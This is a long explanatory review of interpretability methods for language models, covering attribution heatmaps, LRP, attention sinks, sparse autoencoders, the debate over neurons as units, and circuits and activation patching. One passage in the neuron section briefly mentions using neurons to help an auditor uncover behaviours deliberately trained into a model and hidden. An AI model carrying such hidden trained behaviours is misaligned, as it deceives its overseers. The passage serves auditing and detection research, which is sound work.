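Input attribution also misses where a model's knowledge of ordinary facts is stored. When a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an attribution method can correctly credit "capital" and "France", since changing either word would change the answer. But the link between France and Paris is stored in the model's parameters.

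Methods differ in how they handle this. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compare several that divide a logit into contributions. One of them, ALTI-Logit, ends up with two sums:

logit = Σₜ Rₜ + Σₗ Mₗ

Rₜ is what reaches the prediction from token t through the attention heads, and Mₗ is what the MLP block in layer l adds at the final position. The formula leaves out the model's constant terms, called biases. ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the MLP contributions back to the tokens. Other methods trace back through the MLP blocks and assign their contributions to the tokens. If an MLP block supplies "Paris", ALTI-Logit credits the block, while these other methods credit "France". Neither is wrong, but a user who sees only the heatmap can't tell how much of the logit came from the prompt and how much from stored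 knowledge.

Input attribution also leaves out the model's intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may first work out "Texas", a word that isn't in the question, or it may have memorised the answer. An attribution heatmap could highlight "Dallas" and "capital" in both cases.

### What depth adds

The number of hidden steps grows quickly with depth. Every attention or MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so the derivative of the stream after a block is I + J, where I stands for the part that passes through unchanged and J for the block's own effect. The chain rule multiplies these factors together:

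(I + J₁)(I + J₂) … (I + Jₙ)

Multiplying this out gives one term for every set of blocks a signal could pass through. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, has 28 layers and therefore 56 blocks, which makes 2⁵⁶ terms, or about 72 quadrillion. A token's gradient is the sum of all these terms, so a gradient close to zero can mean either that the token had no effect or that it had large effects that cancelled out.

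Gradients in deep networks are also noisy and can change a lot when the input changes a little. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients reduce the noise, but Arras and colleagues object that these methods add settings, such as the number of samples or the baseline, that can't be tuned without a known correct answer. Integrated Gradients also suits text poorly, according to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), because it follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and word embeddings are separate points with no words in between.

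Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit, calls this number relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. In a layer that computes weighted sums, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a neuron, a bias contributes another 2, and the neuron has a relevance of 5. The inputs then receive 3 and 1, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. Because biases absorb some of the relevance, LRP scores usually don't add up exactly to the logit.

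Attention is harder, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input: the attention weights and the vectors they apply to. Early versions of LRP treated the weights as constants and gave all the relevance to the vectors. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the two, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax that produced them. The calculation takes about as much computation as one backward pass. On models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral, Achtibat and colleagues found it more faithful than the alternatives they tested.

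*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split makes the scores depend on how a product is bracketed, using the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network that computes (2 × 3) × 4 first splits the relevance of 24 into 12 for the bracket and 12 for the 4, then splits the bracket's 12 into 6 and 6. The scores for 2, 3 and 4 are therefore 6, 6 and 12. In a network that computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one of the three numbers to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks.

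AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, as older versions of LRP do. Users are unlikely to want an explanation that depends on where the brackets go in a product, even if sensitivity to how a network computes could be welcome in other respects. You et al. also tested BERT, an older language model, on film reviews and found that treating the attention weights as constants, at least in the middle and later layers, brought the scores closer to the effect of removing each word. *Revisiting LRP* finds that existing versions for transformers also lose some of the relevance because they ignore the signals that encode each token's position.

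### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Many heads direct most of their attention to the first token, which in many models is a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS) that precedes every text. Researchers call a token that attracts a lot of attention but carries little meaning an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the heads.

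A plain map of attention weights would therefore show the BOS token as the most important part of almost any prompt. *BOS Summary* (2026) found that the token's internal representation hardly varies with the input, so its high weight carries very little information about the prompt. Heads that attend to it heavily may not matter much. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time and found that, in the deeper layers, the heads with stronger attention sinks were less necessary for answering exam questions.

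*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing too much information between tokens. In one experiment, a model trained with a BOS token lost its sink almost entirely when the researchers left the token out, and its prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A large attribution score for the BOS token therefore reflects a real dependence. But the token is the same in every prompt, so its score can't explain why two prompts led to different answers.

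Attention sinks also make heatmaps hard to read, because heatmaps usually scale their colours by the largest score. If a sink such as the BOS token scores 20 and the most important word scores 1, the word appears at 5% of full colour. Researchers often leave special tokens out of the scaling, which makes the heatmap readable but hides part of the computation.

### Contrastive attribution on real failures

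Most of these problems came to light on short prompts or small test tasks. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, examined how much attribution explains when a language model fails on a standard benchmark. They looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong, paired it with a better alternative, and used AttnLRP to explain the difference:

Δℓ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the better token

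Prompt tokens with positive scores favour the error, and those with negative scores favour the alternative.

Finding suitable pairs was most of the work. Four large language models each proposed the first wrong token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The replacement had to put the answer back on a correct course when the researchers substituted it. They also required Δℓ to exceed 1, which means that the model considered the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the better one. Only a minority of failures met all the conditions:

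| Benchmark | Skill tested | Failures collected | Average input, in tokens | Failures with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Using tools as an agent | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers excluded about two thirds of the failures because they couldn't find a single token that would correct the answer. On EvalPlus, they excluded the most failures one step earlier, because they couldn't identify a first wrong token in 43% of them. Most failures therefore didn't come down to one choice between two tokens that a contrastive score could explain.

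For the clean cases, Tan and colleagues first looked at the heatmap. If it didn't explain the failure, they turned to an attribution graph, which in their version has a node for each token position at each layer and shows how relevance flows between nodes. The heatmap was enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but many failures on MATH remained unexplained even with the graph. The paper's structural analysis covers 57 clean cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, and heatmaps left 23 of them unexplained.

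Most commonly, a relevant word carried too little weight. One prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary for Japan without any commas, but Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and added a comma. The word "commas" didn't count against the comma in its heatmap, but clearly did in the heatmap for the larger Qwen3-4B. In other failures, an irrelevant word carried too much weight. A coding task asked for the even digits between a and b in ascending order, where a could be the larger number. Qwen3-0.6B started its range with "a" instead of the smaller number, and a meaningless fragment of the prompt, "(a", strongly influenced that choice.

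These explanations are useful, but they explain less than they may seem to. A low score for "commas" shows where the failure occurred but not why the instruction had so little effect. The readers also knew what the model had done wrong, which makes it easier to find a word that should have counted for more. Two annotators initially agreed on the outcome category in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed the definitions, agreement reached 88%, but this was measured only on EvalPlus.

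The mathematical failures show what a score for each token can't explain. In one, Qwen3-0.6B was computing 1.0175²⁰ and, after writing "1.4", chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The prompt contained every token it needed. The error was in the arithmetic, and Tan and colleagues think that explaining it may require tracing individual neurons. In another case, the graph showed that the BOS token and the model's internal biases dominated the choice, while the reasoning it had already written contributed very little.

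Tan and colleagues also followed the IFEval failures across larger models and through the training of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. As the logit difference moved towards the correct token, so did the relevance scores, with the biggest change early in training. They take this as evidence that larger models correct the errors for the right reasons. But part of the shift is automatic, because the scores divide up the logit difference and tend to fall when it does. A more informative finding is that the words stating the constraint didn't count against the error in the 0.6B model but clearly did in the 1.7B and 4B models.

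### "First" or an opening bracket

One IFEval case shows what a heatmap leaves out even when it highlights sensible words. Qwen3-0.6B had to repeat a request word for word and then answer it by giving two names for a new tonic, each in double angular brackets. It repeated the request correctly and should then have opened a bracket with the token "<<". Instead it wrote "First", the word that follows the request in the prompt, as if it were still copying.

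The logit difference was 5.25, so the model gave "First" about 190 times the probability of "<<". In the heatmap, the word "First" in the prompt counts strongly in favour of the error, while "<<" and "brackets" count strongly against it. The instruction therefore affected the model's output, but the heatmap doesn't explain why "First" was still so much more likely.

The attribution graph also shows the order in which relevance builds up. In the lower layers, the relevance of "First" and "<<" grows at a similar rate. At layer 16, the relevance of "<<" jumps from 6.72 to 14.0 in absolute terms and overtakes that of "First", mainly because "<<" gathers relevance from earlier words, including "brackets such as". After that, "First" contributes heavily to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, and "<<" at layers 22 and 24. The total from "First" is larger, and the model writes the wrong word.

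So the instruction reached the middle of the network but was outweighed in the later layers. No score at the input could locate the problem this specifically. But the graph adds up all the numbers at each position and layer, so it shows where "First" gained its advantage, not which neurons or attention heads were responsible or what they compute.

### How far these results reach

The models in this study were small. Most of the failures came from Qwen3-0.6B, those on GAIA2 came from Qwen3-4B, and the largest model in any comparison had 8 billion parameters. Stronger models rarely fail because of a comma, and their remaining errors may be more like the unexplained mathematical errors.

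The method also explains only one token at a time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover errors that build up over several steps, which are common when a model acts as an agent. On the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, they switched off the models' written reasoning to make errors easier to locate. When they switched it back on for 21 IFEval cases, 16 kept the same labels. People also had to interpret every heatmap and graph themselves. An attempt to sort the 23 harder cases automatically by the structure of their graphs produced no clear categories.

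### The case for keeping input attribution

Molnar argues that attribution serves people who use language models, whereas research on the models' internals has so far delivered little, "especially not for users". Shapley values and LIME need no access to a model's architecture or weights. Users can also act on attribution scores by rewriting the prompt, whereas they can't change the model's neurons. For someone who wants to know which clause of a long instruction caused a mistake, a score for each clause may be enough.

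The best evidence for this comes from a masking test by Tan and colleagues. For 60 failures across the four benchmarks, they ranked the input tokens by score and masked them from the top until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. With AttnLRP, they had to mask 1.7 tokens on average, and the method worked every time. The version of LRP with constant attention weights also worked every time but needed 2.0 tokens, while the plain gradient needed 3.7 and worked in 96.7% of cases. A prompt writer can therefore use a heatmap to find the few words worth changing.

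The test has two weaknesses. Moving the model away from one wrong token doesn't mean it will give the right answer. Tan and colleagues also compared only these three methods, so it isn't clear how often masking two random tokens would have worked, particularly in prompts as short as those in IFEval.

Computation and access also limit input attribution. Molnar estimates that Shapley values take at least a couple of hundred model calls for a single output token. He also notes that users can't get log-probabilities from GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, so they can see only whether the top token changes, which gives a much rougher explanation. When a provider does reveal log-probabilities, attribution can still be informative about a model whose internals outsiders can't inspect. For example, Kang and colleagues traced GPT-4o mini's trolley mistake to a combination of four words.

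## Which parts of a network should an explanation be about?

An attribution graph like the one for Qwen3-0.6B's "First" error shows only which layers and token positions matter. A more detailed explanation has to break the layers into smaller units. Researchers have tried neurons, attention heads, directions in activation space, features learned by a second network, and pieces of the weights.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, organise their survey of the field around this choice. A mediator is a unit through which the input affects the output, and its indirect effect measures how much it matters. The researcher runs the model, records some measure m, such as a logit, and then runs it again on the same input while forcing the unit Z from its natural value z to another value z′:

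indirect effect = m(Z = z) − m(Z forced to z′)

If setting a neuron to zero lowers the logit of "Paris" from 12 to 9, the neuron's indirect effect is 3. Instead of zero, researchers can use the neuron's average value over many inputs or its value on a different prompt, and this choice strongly affects which neurons look important.

A good unit needs more than a large indirect effect, because the whole network, treated as one unit, has one too. Mueller and colleagues look for units that explain a behaviour with few parts and over a wide range of inputs, cover little else, and stay faithful to the original model. The explanation must also be understandable if it is meant for people, but not if it is only used to edit the model. The researchers consider understandability the hardest of these properties to measure.

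### Neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are already part of the model. To find out what a neuron does, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and reads the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. Its output is also simple, because the model multiplies one fixed vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

Neurons are difficult to use as units of explanation because many seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the accompanying paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic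 (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network overlaps features so that it can store more of them than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for a recognisable property. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles, but far more that are nearly at right angles.

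For example, three features can share two activations if their directions point to the corners of a triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, with a strength of 2, the activations are (2, 0). Multiplying these by each direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the features exactly. But if the first two features are both present with a strength of 2, the activations are (1, 1.73) and the same steps give 1, 1 and 0, so each feature appears at half its real strength. Sharing activations therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

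Anthropic's researchers saw this happen in a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, when many features were present at the same time, each neuron represented one feature and the rest were left out. As features became rarer, the network represented four features with three neurons, and then three with two, as in the triangle.

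Anthropic also tried to remove superposition by training models with an activation function called SoLU, which boosts a layer's largest activations and suppresses the others. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that the share of neurons people could readily explain rose from 35% to 60%. SoLU made the model perform worse until the researchers added a normalisation step, which they later suspected had allowed superposition to return through the smaller activations.

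### Attention heads and directions

Like neurons, attention heads are built into the model, and there are far fewer of them. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, so a researcher can easily switch off each head in turn. But a head's output is a vector, which may carry several kinds of information at once, and what it carries changes with the text.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) avoids part of this problem by choosing heads that spread their attention widely and whose attention depends little on content. Each head divides its attention weights by their total, which barely varies in the chosen heads, so the method replaces it with a constant measured on a sample text. The combined output of several heads then becomes a simple sum over the surrounding tokens. The paper uses this sum to find what some first-layer neurons respond to, including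 one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The approximation isn't suited to heads that attend to particular content, and describing the heads alone cannot explain what the MLP blocks do with the information they receive.

A direction can represent a property that no single neuron captures, because it combines many activations with different weights. A common way to find one in a language model is to average the activations over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. The direction can serve as a probe, which detects the property, or as a steering vector, which researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Someone has to think of the property first, as with TCAV's concept vectors, which are also directions.

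Explanations that use directions also depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model represents high-level concepts as directions. If so, adding a longer vector should strengthen its concept, and adding two vectors should combine their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both predictions. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on how strongly he applies it. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

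Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they show how a model can respond to a direction, not how it usually responds to directions found by averaging. He replies that nobody has defined a "natural" direction in a way that excludes his. He accepts that some directions may well be linear, but advises researchers to test each intervention rather than assume linearity.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

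A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for directions without a list of concepts to start from. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations x at one point in the model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the standard form:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction. The vectors wᵢ and dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ are learned. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has entries. In the classic version, training minimises this loss, averaged over a large number of activations:

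loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction x̂. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The directions are kept at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the strengths.

Suppose x is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Leaving out the constants, there are two exact ways to rebuild x:

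| Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The single feature has the lower loss. Reducing its strength from 5 to 4.95 lowers the loss slightly further, to 0.4975, so the penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong its features are.

If 3 and 4 are the strengths of two properties that often occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", the loss is lower with a single "red triangle" feature, even if later layers use the two properties separately. A low loss therefore shows that the activations can be written as a sum of a few parts, but not that the model computes with those parts. The sum also leaves any difference between x and x̂ unexplained.

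SAEs became popular despite these weaknesses because their features were much easier to label than neurons. Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

### Evidence against relying on SAE features

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly, while a single SAE feature did much worse. Probes that combined about twenty features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

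If SAEs recovered the concepts a model uses, their features should have been good at this task. However, the linear probe needed labelled examples of harmful prompts, and the DeepMind team still considered SAEs useful for exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what to look for, which is what SAEs were designed for. Results on steering are also disputed. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs, but a later paper reported that SAEs can do better than those baselines.

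Zhang and Wang found a different problem in October 2026, after evaluating hundreds of SAEs. Most evaluations average over all the features equally, but some features account for much more of the activation than others. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's dominance, its share of the total on an input:

ρᵢ = fᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼ

In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically accounted for nearly 8% of this total. In some SAEs their share was over 30%. The most dominant features were also harder to interpret and more redundant, with several pointing in almost the same direction. An SAE can therefore get a good average score even though the features that contribute most to its explanations are the least clear.

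A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't necessarily help separate concepts. Among sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2 Small, greater sparsity was associated with greater dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and design. Zhang and Wang suspect the penalty may partly concentrate activation in a few features instead of separating concepts.

They also show that an ordinary test can miss that a feature is polysemantic. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text may contain neither name, in which case the test can't reveal that an explanation mentioning only Socrates is incomplete. Tests of neurons have the same problem.

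### Pieces of the weights

Activations exist only while a model processes an input, whereas its weights stay the same for every input. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights themselves. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. The pieces are trained to add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed on any given input. To test whether a piece is needed, the method weakens or removes it and checks whether the output changes.

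Pieces need not match neurons. A single piece can describe two neurons that both compute a + b, and the weights of one neuron can be divided among several pieces. Unlike an SAE, the method starts from the parameters the model computes with and covers all of them. But the optimisation is demanding, and people still have to work out what each piece does.

Another approach treats the connections between features as the units. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer and calculates how strongly each feature affects the others through the residual stream. But crowded directions overlap, so unrelated features can appear connected. In the triangle example, any two features have an overlap of −0.5, even if they are unrelated.

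Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They score each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that many connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Someone who read such a model's connections like lines of code would therefore find many that serve no purpose.

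### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from neurons needed no more units than those built from SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement.

The argument reached a wider public in October through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata helped discover the cat-and-car neuron and now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he believes the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

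Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of the new version's were. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. This is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron when they have too few neurons, at least in this image classifier.

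For language models, his main evidence is an audit of Qwen3-32B. The neurons in such models differ slightly from those described earlier, because each multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream:

activation = SiLU(x · w_gate) × (x · w_up)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The activation can be positive or negative because the second number can be, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole" of the neuron. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

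He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these patterns were unrelated.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to the output. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a vector makes more likely later in the network. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", a name that doesn't appear in an automated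 description of when it fires.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

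In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. GPT-3's residual stream, for example, has 12,288 entries, while about 4.7 million neurons write to it. She argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and notes that in one parameter decomposition, the MLP blocks had fewer active pieces than neurons.

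### How far the numbers depend on thresholds

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

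The 92.2% are different neurons from token to token, so we can't remove them from the model permanently. The 2.9% rise in loss isn't negligible either. If the original loss were 2.0, the rise would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average. The weak activations could also matter a lot on a small number of texts without raising the average loss much.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, point out that the test left one expert untouched, a shared one that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When they ranked all the active neurons together, it needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. They then applied this limit to 23 open models. In every family of ordinary, or dense, models, larger versions needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

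| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For a person trying to follow a model's computation, the number of neurons involved matters more than their share of the total. Even if 286,000 neurons each had a clear label, nobody could read all the labels for one token. An explanation of a particular answer therefore has to select the few neurons that matter and show how they combine into a circuit.

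Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this a fairly easy test. For a neuron that fires on Colorado, passages about Utah would be harder to tell from passages about Colorado. Also, if a neuron fires in only one passage out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

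The descriptions also let a model simulate a neuron's activations token by token. Replacing the neuron with this simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching it off. But this result applies to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. Their descriptions are also less precise for weaker activations, where Anthropic's researchers had suspected that SoLU hides superposition.

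Cammarata acknowledges how much his estimate depends on such choices. For example, one neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one job or several depends on how weak an activation the auditor still counts and how broadly they define "one job". When he considered only strong activations in small samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He describes the 90% figure as a rough guide, and inneratom-ai plan to test it with a labelling study.

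The 1% figure in Shone and Dunlap's work comes from a narrower test, which counts only unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at the same time. The "John" neuron passes this test, but its activation alone doesn't reveal which John the model is processing. The result also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients from some token positions distort the lens's readings, and they propose a corrected version.

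Other researchers soon criticised Cammarata's essay. Newsroom America quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. They responded before the more detailed November papers appeared, but Hilton's objection still applies, because labelling every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together.

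testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results came from. Interpretability is most needed when a model does something unexpected, so the post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense text, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

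In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons, which unlike SAEs require no second network, on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had similarly done worse than probes at DeepMind. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden.

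## What does a circuit explain that a heatmap cannot?

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A heatmap of the prompt could look the same whether the model worked out "Texas" first or had memorised the answer. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the steps between the prompt and the answer. Explaining those steps means describing a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carry out an identifiable computation.

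In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the "Texas" step inside Haiku. They used features that a second network had learned from the model's activations, and grouped the ones active on this prompt by the kinds of text they fire on. One group fires on Dallas and another on Texas. A third makes the model more likely to name a capital, and a fourth makes it more likely to write "Austin". Their diagram of the connections has one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin".

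The diagram was only a hypothesis, so they tested it on Haiku itself by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas".

Then they swapped the intermediate step from Texas to California. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features that stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't account for that answer.

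Haiku also seems to have such a link, because Lindsey and colleagues found direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. The model therefore both works out the answer in two steps and takes a shortcut on the same prompt.

### Activation patching

The California swap is a variant of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run to test whether it causes the output. The standard procedure needs two similar prompts with different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

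1. **Clean run:** run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the logits.
3. **Patched run:** run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP block, with the saved value. The later layers then compute from the new value as usual.

The result is the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores. If D is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome",

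effect = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

With some invented logits:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Patched | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The effect is (2 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.625, so this one activation restores 62.5% of the difference between the prompts. A researcher repeats the third run for every attention head or MLP block and looks for the largest effects. Zhang and Nanda recommend logits over probabilities partly because probabilities can hide components that make the right answer less likely.

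Patching finds only the parts of the model that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching between them won't find the components that handle English. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard this as an advantage, because researchers can choose what to study by choosing the pair of prompts. For instance, pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would help locate where the model represents the prompt's language.

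The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Earlier work on factual recall added random noise to the landmark's embedding instead of naming another landmark. In GPT-2 XL, the effect of the MLP blocks then peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the landmarks instead, the peak was no longer prominent. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise disrupts the model by giving it inputs unlike any it normally receives, and recommend swapping tokens.

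Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Patching clean values into the corrupted run tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and patching corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B, that both feed a third, C:

| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
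|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both A and B. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, but the table shows that this isn't always true.

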